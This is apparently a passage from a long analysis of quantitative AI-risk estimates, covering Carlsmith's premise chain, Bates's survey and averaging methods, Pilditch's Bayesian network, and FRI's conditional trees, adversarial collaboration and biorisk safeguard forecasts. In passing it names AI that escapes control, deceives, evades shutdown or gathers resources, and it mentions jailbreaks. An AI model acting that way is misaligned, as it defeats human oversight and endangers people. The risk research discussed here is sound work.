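In 2023 the MTAIR team rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, the program they had used for their earlier map. A user sets six sliders, one for each premise, and sees the product after each step. The user can also include the reviewers' answers, separately or together, and choose how much weight to give each reviewer.

The team added "outside views", meaning estimates based on how similar predictions or events have turned out, with no account of the steps involved. They chose five kinds of comparison:

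- what happens to a species when a more intelligent one appears
- earlier predictions of human extinction
- claims that the present century is unusually important
- the record of long-range forecasting in general
- predictions that a particular technology would transform society

The first is mostly a reason to think the risk is high, and the record of past predictions is mostly a reason to be cautious about believing that. The user decides how strongly such comparisons point to a catastrophe and how much weight to give them relative to the six premises. A weight of 3 on the premises makes them count three times as much as the outside view. If the weights work as in an ordinary average, a user who gets 5% from the premises and 20% from the outside view ends up with about 9%. With equal weights, which the workshop participants preferred to the default, the same user ends up with 12.5%.

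Switching reviewers changes the result far more than this, from 44% with Kokotajlo's answers to almost zero with Thorstad's. The premises on disempowerment and alignment difficulty can change Carlsmith's total the most when varied alone (see the last column of the table of reviewers' answers). Varying all the premises at once lowers the median but barely changes the average.

Mixing in an outside view also makes interventions look less effective. If a programme halves the probability of one premise, the risk calculated from the premises falls from 5% to 2.5%, but the total in the equal-weights example falls only from 12.5% to 11.25%. The outside view isn't broken into premises, so the calculation leaves its 20% estimate unchanged. Someone who believes that estimate should also ask how the programme would change it.

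### What the premises suggest about interventions

Carlsmith says he isn't addressing which interventions are available or how they compare, but his premises help to show where one might work. Because the alignment difficulty premise compares safe systems with unsafe ones, its probability could fall if researchers made safe systems cheaper and more capable, or if governments used liability and testing rules to make unsafe ones less attractive to deploy. Better reporting of AI accidents could lower the probabilities of both high-impact failures and disempowerment, since Carlsmith expects people to learn from warnings at both steps. The timelines premise needs more care, because an agreement that delayed APS systems until 2071 would remove all of the risk in his calculation even if it only postponed the danger.

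Lowering either alignment difficulty or disempowerment from 40% to 30% brings the risk from 5.1% to 3.9%, so multiplication alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The earlier choice between two pathogen programmes depended on the effect and cost of each, but Carlsmith's argument has no parameter for the effect of any policy.

A funder also cannot always change one premise's probability and leave the others alone. If alignment research lowered the probability that alignment is difficult from 40% to 20%, the problems remaining in the worlds where it is still difficult would probably be the worst ones, so the probability of high-impact failures might rise from 65% to 80%. The total would then fall to 3.2%, rather than the 2.6% given by halving the alignment premise alone.

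The MTAIR team's example of a successful model set out the options as well as the assumptions and objectives. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had argued for decades about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California. The model helped 20 of the 22 organisations agree on a plan, which the state legislature then made law. Carlsmith's argument would need a similar list of options, with an estimated effect for each, before it could help anyone decide what to fund.

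## What uncertainty about the inputs and the structure changes

Carlsmith multiplied six point estimates, although he was unsure of every one. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers put into a model, and structural uncertainty is doubt about which claims and connections the model should contain. Alex Bates, a health economist who posts as Froolow, wrote an essay on each kind, and both essays start from Carlsmith's premises.

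### A survey mixed at random

Bates wrote *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* for a contest held by the Future Fund, a philanthropy that wanted to test its own estimates. The fund put the chance of a catastrophe at about 15% if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and had said that a figure of 3% would greatly change its plans. To match the fund's question, Bates dropped Carlsmith's timelines premise and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people use AI to cause on purpose. Bates then surveyed 42 readers of three online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

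| Step (each assumes the ones above) | All 42 | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
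| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Total, when asked for directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Bates went beyond the product by using a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one person's answer at random, separately for each of the six questions, and multiplies the six answers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. About half of these simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, while roughly 5% had a risk of 50% or more. The simple average was 9.65%, but Bates chose a geometric mean, 1.6%, as the headline figure.

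Bates explains the low figure by pointing out that high and low answers don't cancel out in a chain. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give about 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% can't raise that. This is correct and explains why so many of the simulated worlds look safe, but it doesn't follow that the risk is lower than people thought.

### Why spread leaves the expected risk alone

If the inputs X₁ to Xₙ are independent of one another, the mean of their product equals the product of their means:

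E[X₁ × X₂ × … × Xₙ] = E[X₁] × E[X₂] × … × E[Xₙ]

Replacing a single number with a range that has the same mean does not change the expected risk, however wide the range is. If three premises each have a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance, there are eight equally likely combinations.

| Premises at 0.9 | Combinations | Risk in each |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 0.729 |
| Two | 3 | 0.081 |
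| One | 3 | 0.009 |
| None | 1 | 0.001 |

The risk is below 0.1 in seven of the eight cases, and the geometric mean (the eighth root of the product of all eight risks) is 0.027. But the arithmetic mean is 0.125, the same as if all three premises had a probability of 0.5, and most of it comes from the one dangerous combination.

The same check applies to Bates's own results. If 5% of the worlds have a risk of at least 50%, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the expected risk, which is more than 1.6%. When a reader asked, Bates multiplied the simple averages of the answers to each question and got 9.74%, almost the same as the 9.65% from the simulation.

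So the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes mostly from the way Bates averaged, and has little to do with uncertainty. In both cases Bates used the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p into odds of p / (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability. This gives a higher figure than a simple average when the probabilities are all above 50%, and a lower one when they are all below it. The method therefore raised the averages for the individual questions, where most answers were high, but lowered the average of the multiplied risks, most of which were low.

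| How to combine the answers | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average each step, then multiply | 9.74% | 18.7% |
| Mix people's answers, multiply, then average | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The bottom row matters because the formula above holds only for independent inputs. People who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others, and mixing their answers at random removes that pattern. Keeping each person's answers together raises the simple average from under 10% to 17.3%. In the three-premise example, if the premises are always high or low together, the mean rises from 0.125 to 0.365. Bates accepted that the mixing might roughly halve the result, but thought this tolerable when the estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

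The bottom row also casts doubt on Bates's view that the respondents were consistent. Bates based that view on the 18.7% being close to the 23.2% they gave directly, and both figures are geometric means of odds. But the like-for-like comparison is between the 23.2% and the 2.3% from multiplying each person's own answers, which is a tenth as large. Part of the gap may come from Bates changing answers of 0% to 1%, which keeps direct answers from being tiny but not the product of six answers. The rest looks like the problem some of Carlsmith's reviewers had noticed in their own numbers.

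### The dispute over averages

The geometric mean of odds makes sense for combining forecasts from several people who have each seen some of the evidence on one question. A simple average barely distinguishes a forecast of 99% from one of 99.99%, but the geometric mean reflects that the second has a hundredth of the chance of being wrong. Supporters also cite two large tests on past forecasts, in which the geometric mean of odds did better than the simple average and the median.

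The geometric mean of odds makes less sense when the estimates come from rival theories and only one can be right. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another, and doesn't know which to trust. The simple average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. In a more extreme case from the same debate, one surveyor thinks a holiday home has a 50% chance of collapsing tonight, and another says one in ten trillion. Nobody should sleep there, even though the geometric mean of odds is only about one in three million.

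One of Bates's critics applied this to the chain. Suppose one expert gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%. If they are equally likely to be right, the risk is the simple average, 47%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 0.4%. Bates preferred 0.4% as a summary because the simple average would hardly change if the first expert's total were 1% instead of one in a million. That is true, but it doesn't give a funder a reason to act as though the risk were 0.4%, since it is worth spending a lot of money to insure against an even chance that the second expert is right.

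Bates had only a weak preference for the geometric mean and intended the main point to be that any single number hides the distribution. The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* notes that the judges don't endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### When the spread does matter

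A funder deciding whether to pay for a programme needs the arithmetic mean of the risk. In the three-premise example, a programme that halves the risk in every case reduces it by 0.0625 on average. Using the geometric mean of 0.027 would give an estimated reduction less than a quarter as large.

The spread matters a great deal when a funder is deciding whether to do research first. Suppose a safeguard would remove all of the risk in the example, and its cost is equivalent to a risk of 0.1, so it is worth buying only if the risk is higher than that. Buying it now brings an expected gain of 0.125 − 0.1 = 0.025. A funder who first learned all three probabilities would buy it in only one case out of eight, gaining 0.629 in that case, or about 0.079 on average. The research is therefore worth about 0.054, about twice the expected gain from buying without it. Learning the first premise's probability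 alone would be worth 0.0375. If every premise's probability were known to be exactly 0.5, the mean risk would be the same, but the research would be worth nothing.

This supports Bates's advice to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. Bates compares the situation to buying a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. If a builder reveals that an incompetent electrician wired some of the houses nearby, which have a 50% risk, while the others have a 1% risk, the buyer should find out who wired theirs before choosing insurance.

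The comparison assumes there is a fact to discover, like the electrician's name, but a survey of opinions doesn't guarantee that there is one. Two people may both say 50%, one because they think the outcome depends on chance events decades away, the other because they think alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and can't tell which. Research could help the second person much more than the first, though they gave the same answer. Bates didn't ask for ranges, and some respondents complained that a single number couldn't express what they thought. Half of the simulated worlds have a risk below 3%, but this shows how the answers combine, so it isn't strong evidence of a 50% chance that the real risk is below 3%.

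Bates also looked for the question whose answer best separates worlds where the risk is below 3% from those where it is above 35%. Leaving aside deliberate misuse, that question was whether an AI with some power could go on to disempower nearly everyone. Experts and the whole group also differed most on this question, at 76% and 57% respectively. It is a sensible candidate for study, but whether answering it would improve a decision depends on which interventions are available, and Bates's model contains none.

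### How the sensitivity checks turned out

When Bates repeated the analysis using only the experts' answers, the share of worlds with a risk below 3% fell from about half to 35–40%. The share was also 35–40% using the numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, with their odds raised by half and AGI taken as certain. Without those adjustments, the same numbers also gave far more low-risk worlds than high-risk ones. The lopsided pattern disappeared, as it should, when Bates varied Carlsmith's own estimates by at most 1%.

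These checks show that wide disagreement about the inputs to a chain produces many low-risk worlds, but they don't support the headline figure of 1.6%. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the geometric mean to about 7%, so the headline figure depended heavily on a few extreme answers.

All of the checks also kept Carlsmith's chain of steps. Bates had searched online forums for models with explicit steps and probabilities and found eleven: Carlsmith's and ten reviews that reused his steps. Critics objected that using a chain made the multiple-stage fallacy more likely.

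Reversing the three-premise example shows how much the structure matters. Suppose humanity survives only if three safeguards all work, and each has a 0.1 or 0.9 chance of working. The chance of survival is then below 0.1 in seven cases out of eight. The spread in the inputs is the same as before, but catastrophe is now likely in most cases instead of unlikely.

Bates replied that people who favoured a different structure should publish one with numbers, since Soares's list of conditions for survival had no numbers that a survey could use. Bates also merged some of Carlsmith's steps, leaving four. This produced fewer worlds with extremely low risk and hardly changed the geometric mean. But the shorter model is still a chain of steps, so the test provides little evidence about routes that bypass the chain. Bates agreed that structural uncertainty needed its own essay.

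### A race instead of a chain

That essay, an entry for the 2023 Open Philanthropy contest, accounts for when events happen, which Carlsmith's chain leaves out as a simplification. Bates treated the result as depending on which of three things happens first: AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe, some other catastrophe occurs, or researchers solve alignment so completely that the danger disappears.

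The inputs came from the same survey, which had also asked for dates. The median respondent expected an AI catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. With those dates alone, the solution would always come too late. Bates instead drew dates at random from people's answers and kept the probability of each step fixed at its average, so that any difference would come from the new structure. The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

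Here, unlike in the chain, the spread of the inputs can change the mean of the output. In an invented example, a catastrophe is equally likely to be due in 2045, 2055 or 2065, and a solution is equally likely to arrive in 2050, 2060 or 2070. If we use only the middle dates, the solution arrives five years too late. But the solution comes first in three of the nine equally likely pairs of dates, so there is a one-in-three chance that the catastrophe is prevented.

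There are reasons to doubt the size of the reduction. Much of the probability moved from out-of-control AI to other disasters, such as nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship, and reaching a different catastrophe first does not improve safety. Respondents may also have already allowed for a timely solution when they estimated how likely AI was to disempower humanity, in which case the race lowers the risk twice for the same reason. Bates admitted to knowing little about alignment and warned that a single, complete solution was probably unrealistic. An exploratory version, in which a reliable test for misaligned AI could also prevent a catastrophe, lowered the risk further.

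The race structure is more useful than the 6.7% figure because it accounts for how much time alignment researchers have, which interventions can change and the chain left out. In Carlsmith's calculation, a delay matters only if it extends past the 2070 deadline, but in the race any delay gives researchers more time. Moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk in Bates's model, though the model didn't address whether anyone would use the extra time well. Faster alignment research would help for the same reason.

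### Letting one fact affect several steps

Toby Pilditch, a specialist in reasoning under uncertainty, entered the Future Fund contest with a Bayesian network of eleven yes-or-no claims. In the network, a catastrophe requires that somebody builds AGI and that the AGI has misaligned goals, can escape human control, and has enough power. All four conditions depend on whether there is a workable design for an AI that plans strategically. People's incentive to build and deploy such an AI also matters, and it falls if they can see that the AI is dangerous.

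Pilditch took some inputs from earlier reports, including Carlsmith's, and ran the network 10,000 times for each year with the numbers drawn from ranges. The risk of a catastrophe was 1.68% by 2070 (standard deviation 1.25 percentage points) and 6.53% by 2100. If somebody has built AGI by 2070, the 2070 risk is 5.32%.

The similarity Pilditch noted between the 1.68% and Bates's 1.6% is a coincidence. Pilditch's figure includes a two-in-three chance that nobody builds AGI by 2070, while Bates assumed that somebody does and reported a geometric mean. The closest comparison is between Pilditch's 5.32% and Bates's simple average of 9.65%, although these cover different periods.

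With the connections between conditions included, the averages of Pilditch's inputs give a risk of about 1.6% by 2070. Treating the conditions as independent and multiplying their overall probabilities would give only 0.5%. The conditions tend to occur together because a workable design makes all of them possible. The link from visible danger to weaker incentives lowers the risk, which would be about 2.4% without it.

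That link also lets the network represent research that helps people recognise a dangerous AI. Pilditch assumed a 50% chance that people would fail to recognise one by 2070. Halving that chance lowers the estimated risk from 1.6% to about 0.9%. In Carlsmith's chain, an analyst would have to guess how the same research affects several premises at once.

But the benefit depends on what people do once they recognise the danger. Pilditch gave only a 1% chance that they would still want an AI they knew to be misaligned and able to escape control, and described such numbers as speculative. If competitive pressure, which worried Carlsmith, raised that chance to 30%, the research would lower the risk only from about 2.1% to 1.6%.

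The incentive claim alone needs sixteen conditional probabilities, and Pilditch marked the placeholders among them as good subjects for further study. Adding the missing connections reduced the structural uncertainty but created new parameters that no expert had yet estimated.

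## Conditional trees: finding the questions that would change minds

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts useful to policymakers, asks each expert for far fewer conditional probabilities than a network like Pilditch's needs. An interviewer starts with the expert's probability for a distant catastrophe and asks what could happen sooner that would change it most. The answers form a conditional tree, a simplified Bayesian network linking those earlier events to the catastrophe.

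FRI tried this on the risk that AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 people remaining) by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes hour-long interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person usually began with 2030, suggested events with at least a 10% chance of happening by then, picked the most informative one, and estimated the extinction risk if that event happened. The interviewer then repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070.

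Most answers were too vague for anyone to say later whether they had come true. One expert imagined AI locking many people out of control of their own lives, as if they were on a blacklist, followed by an inadequate response. FRI's question writers turned this into a question about whether at least one of five events would happen in some country by 2030. For example, AI systems might keep 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or cut 1% of the population off from their money for a year. McCaslin and colleagues call this "administrative disempowerment". The final question doesn't include the inadequate response.

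The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, all of whom put the risk of extinction below 1%, spent one minute judging each question. They then spent about twenty minutes each on a smaller set, which eventually included 13 tree questions and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

### How much a question tells a forecaster

For each question, a forecaster gives the probability of the catastrophe (U), the probability of the nearer event (c), and the probability of the catastrophe if the event happens. The probability if it doesn't happen follows from these:

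P(U | not c) = [P(U) − P(c) × P(U | c)] / [1 − P(c)]

FRI calls its score for a question "value of information", but the score measures a change in belief. Barrett's cost-based measure, by contrast, counted information as valuable when it led to a better choice of intervention. FRI's formula is

VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U | not c), P(U)]

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new probability p is from an old one q:

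KL[p, q] = p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn, so FRI divides the score by the highest one possible for that person. This is what they would gain from an oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen:

Maximum = −P(U) × ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) × ln(1 − P(U))

One superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 0.1% and the chance of administrative disempowerment at 0.5%. They would raise their extinction estimate to 10% if disempowerment happened, and the estimate would fall to about 0.05% if it didn't.

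| Outcome | Probability | New risk | KL | Probability × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It happens | 0.005 | 10% | 0.367 | 0.00183 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.995 | 0.05% | 0.00015 | 0.00015 |
| Total | | | | 0.00198 |

The maximum score for a risk of 0.1% is 0.00791, so the question scores 25% of the maximum. That is high for an event with a 1 in 200 chance, because half of this person's total risk lies in the world where the event happens.

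A fairly likely event can also leave a forecaster's view unchanged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a set of data and code from a related study, includes forecasts from someone who gave a 15% chance of serious AI-driven cyber attacks by 2030. This person put the risk from AI at 3% whether or not the attacks happened, so the question scores zero.

### What eight forecasters can show

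Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the tree questions scored nine times as high on average as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning a gap this large would be unlikely if there were no real difference). For later deadlines, they scored eleven times as high, but the evidence was weaker (p = .10). The table gives some of the average scores as a share of the maximum. The experts were a separate group of eleven, and only four to six of them answered each question.

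| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.3% | – |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.18% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 15% |
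| AI passes a Turing test set for a well-known bet (popular question) | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |

The comparison favours the tree questions because FRI chose most of them for doing well in the first round, whereas it chose the others for their popularity. FRI picked two tree questions at random from the bottom half, and one of these, about AI systems making purchases on their own, scored 0.02%, lower than seven of the ten popular questions. So the result applies to a selection of the better tree questions, and a typical one of the 75 might do no better than a popular question. The first round was also an unreliable filter. It eliminated the question about AI killing a million people, which scored highest when FRI brought it back in a later survey.

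With so few forecasters, one person can also decide a question's rank. The 3.6% average for administrative disempowerment comes mostly from the one forecaster in the worked example who gave 25%. Without that person, the average would be about 0.5%, and the tree questions with a 2030 deadline would be roughly six times as informative as the popular ones instead of nine. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions. Their panel gives some evidence that interviews designed to find informative questions can do so, but it can't establish which question is best.

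The experts' favourite question shows how wording can affect the scores. On average, they would raise their estimate by half if there were no aligned AGI by 2070, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by a fifth. The question also resolves as "yes" if nobody has built AGI by then, and McCaslin and colleagues suspect that the superforecasters had this case in mind.

Scores for single questions don't show how the answers combine, so seven of the superforecasters also considered all sixteen combinations of four high-scoring events. On average, they put the risk at 0.94%. It rose to about ten times that if all four events happened, and fell to about a third if none did. The average again depended heavily on one person, whose estimate of 4.2% supplied nearly two-thirds of it.

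Conditional forecasts are also hard to make. Many of the superforecasters first gave logically impossible answers, in which they rated the event and the catastrophe together as more likely than the catastrophe alone. The survey prompted them to correct this, but nobody knows how accurate such forecasts are over several decades.

### Two camps look for a shared crux

In the trees study, the superforecasters' average estimate was 0.25% and the experts' was 17%. FRI had seen a similar gap in an earlier tournament, and in April and May 2023 it brought 22 people together to find out why. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

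Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, and eleven were experts concerned about AI. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. They read background material, debated online, and met in pairs every two weeks to explain each other's views and look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned expert spent 31.

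The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public had responded to AI risk. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began.

To find questions that might narrow the gap, FRI uses a measure it calls the value of discrimination (VOD). If D is the present disagreement between two people, and D(c) and D(not c) are their disagreements after each possible answer,

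VOD = D − [P(c) × D(c) + P(not c) × D(not c)]

A positive value means the two people should expect to disagree less once they know the answer, and a negative value means they should expect to disagree more. McCaslin and colleagues calculate D by applying the KL formula in both directions, but a gap in percentage points is easier to follow. Since the two people may also disagree about how likely the event is, FRI calculates P(c) from the geometric mean of their odds.

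In an invented example, a concerned expert gives the event a 50% chance and a sceptic gives it 10%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 25%.

| | Expert's risk | Sceptic's risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| The event happens | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points |
| The event doesn't happen | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

The expected gap is 0.25 × 24.5 + 0.75 × 9.5 = 13.25 points, so the VOD is 5.75 points, or about 30% of the present gap. All of this reduction comes from their disagreement about the event's probability. If both had given it the same probability, the expected gap would stay at 19 points however much the answer changed their estimates, provided the expert remained the more worried of the two, because each person's present estimate is the average of the two estimates they might hold later.

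One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to reduce the gap between them from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. The sceptics, who gave little weight to theoretical arguments, would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress produced no such finding.

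### Why most of the gap remained

Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute adds in its summary that if one question could be expected to remove much of a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains much of the disagreement, because each side could summarise most of the other's arguments. But a reader of the summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out the first argument on that group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics themselves argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Each side was multiplying steps towards the outcome it considered unlikely, so the omission concerns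 the same choice of structure that Carlsmith and Soares disputed.

The two groups also disagreed about the long term, although both expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low well-being.

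So the groups disagreed about more than timing. The sceptics gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100, compared with the concerned group's 32%. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and thought it would be hard to kill everyone. The concerned group started from what has often happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Events before 2030 would be unlikely to settle which starting point is better.

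For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that trusted people changing their minds would indicate surprising new evidence. If so, the question is useful for predicting beliefs, but not for finding out what the evidence would be.

Small changes of mind aren't unusual in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, and 24% that they hadn't. Another 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that they now knew when each side's theory held.

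### The questions since 2024

It is too early for a proper test of the trees. In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question and four of the nearer ones to public forecasting, and the earliest deadline among them is 2030. Of the 75 original questions, only one has a deadline in 2026. A "yes" requires at least two of three developments:

- Journals with above-average impact have published at least three review articles written entirely by AI.
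- At least three apps written entirely by AI are in commercial use.
- More than 70% of the authors of leading mechanical engineering papers say they couldn't do their current research without AI.

The superforecasters spent only a minute judging this question, so even a clear answer would be a poor test of how well they predict their own changes of mind.

Some of the 2030 questions can resolve as "yes" early. The one on deceptive AI does so if a leading laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems behaved deceptively. Laboratories have published test results of this kind since 2024, so on a literal reading the answer is already "yes". The superforecasters had given a "yes" a 32% chance and said that, on average, it would roughly triple their estimates of the risk. They may have had something more serious in mind, since the question's other criteria involve an official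 inquiry or an incident that causes damage. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed the same problem with cruxes in general, because a sceptic may expect most "yes" answers to be harmless cases that only technically meet the criteria.

Two superforecasters raised their estimates between July 2023 and the first half of 2024, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events, or the exercise of thinking through the combinations, may have influenced them. Neither change shows whether people update as they said they would, because none of the questions had reached its deadline. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking the participants again from 2030 and comparing the new estimates with the predicted ones. Until then, the evidence will be skewed towards events that happened, because a question can be settled before its deadline only if its event happens.

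### Changing a belief and changing a decision

A question can score highly on FRI's measure and still be useless for choosing an intervention. One of the sceptics said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. For someone with that view, an answer that moved the estimate from one figure to the other wouldn't change the choice of intervention. It could matter to someone considering a very costly measure, such as a long pause in AI development, that is worthwhile only if the risk is high.

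The reverse can happen too. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe from AI is 10%, and a funder knows that all of it comes either from misaligned AI or from people misusing AI, with equal probability. An alignment programme would remove 30% of the risk from misaligned AI, and a security programme at the same cost would remove 20% of the risk from misuse. The funder can afford only one.

| | If the danger is misaligned AI | If the danger is misuse | Average |
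|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Removed by the alignment programme | 3 points | 0 | 1.5 points |
| Removed by the security programme | 0 | 2 points | 1 point |
| Removed by the better programme for each case | 3 points | 2 points | 2.5 points |

A study that found the source of the danger would raise the expected reduction from 1.5 to 2.5 points. Yet FRI's measure would score it zero, because the total risk is 10% whichever source the study found.

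Like the MTAIR map, conditional trees don't distinguish a warning sign from a cause. McCaslin and colleagues let the experts choose any informative event, whether or not it would make extinction more likely. For example, the experts took administrative disempowerment to be a sign of dangerous AI. A law against AI systems blocking voters could prevent one form of this disempowerment but might do little about the dangerous AI.

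A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the trees study raised a related objection. The experts' average answers implied that extinction was more than twice as likely after a warning event as without one, but such an event might also frighten governments into acting and so reduce the risk. Both effects are possible, because the event would be evidence that AI is dangerous and the response to it could make AI safer. A funder who wants to prepare governments for a warning needs to know the effect of the response. The question about administrative disempowerment leaves out the response, so it can't separate the two effects.

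McCaslin and colleagues suggest that regulators who mainly track AI's abilities and investment in it may be overvaluing those signals, since the experts favoured questions about alignment and actual harm. This is weak evidence, as it comes from eleven people. It also concerns which signals would change estimates of the risk, not what any policy would achieve. In a later stage of FRI's forecasting work, experts and forecasters predict which policies would reduce the risk most and what they would cost.

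## Forecasting the risk with and without a safeguard

The most direct way to estimate an intervention's effect is to ask people for the probability of the catastrophe with and without it. For FRI's conditional trees, experts looked for events that would change their minds, whether or not anyone could cause them. A later FRI study focused on safeguards that governments and AI companies could adopt.

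### What two safeguards might achieve

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how much language models might increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that 27 of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and that most had a doctorate.

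Participants first forecast the risk with no assumptions, and then for thirteen scenarios in which language models had gained a particular ability. In two of the scenarios, AI enabled some share of non-experts (10% or 50%) to make live influenza virus. For these, participants also considered two safeguards:

- AI companies keep their most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody can download them, and protect them against "jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions.
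- Major economies require companies that make DNA and RNA to order to screen their customers and what they ask for.

| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards in place | 0.4% |

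In the influenza scenario, AI raises the risk from 0.3% to 1.25%, and the safeguards would lower it to 0.4%. They would therefore remove about 89% of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points), or 68% of the total. Starting from the 1.5% in the virology scenario would exaggerate their effect, because participants judged the safeguards against the influenza scenario.

The 89% is probably still a little too high. The 0.3% forecast makes no assumption about whether AI gains the ability, so it already includes some chance that it does. For an expert who thinks that chance is 10%, the risk without the ability is (0.3 − 0.1 × 1.25) / 0.9, or about 0.19%. AI then adds 1.06 percentage points, and the safeguards remove 80% of that.

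A larger problem is that these are medians, and the change in a median can differ greatly from the change a typical expert expects. Here are three invented experts whose medians match the study's:

| | Without safeguards | With both | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20% |
| Expert B | 1.25% | 1.0% | 20% |
| Expert C | 5% | 0.2% | 96% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 20% |

The median risk estimate falls by 68% with the safeguards, although two of the three experts expect them to remove only a fifth of the risk. Calculating each expert's reduction first and then taking the median is a better way to judge how well a safeguard works.

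The 0.4% is also a forecast for both safeguards together, so funders can't use it to decide which to fund first. If the safeguards worked independently and equally well, the first one adopted would remove about two-thirds of the added risk and the second only about another fifth, so the first would look three times as valuable.

Direct forecasts also don't show the reasoning behind them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead converts the results of AI capability tests into an estimate of the risk from attackers acting alone. Six experts and five superforecasters gave their own estimates for comparison. A reader who doubts an estimate derived from test results in this way can look for the assumption responsible for it.

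### When the assumed ability arrives

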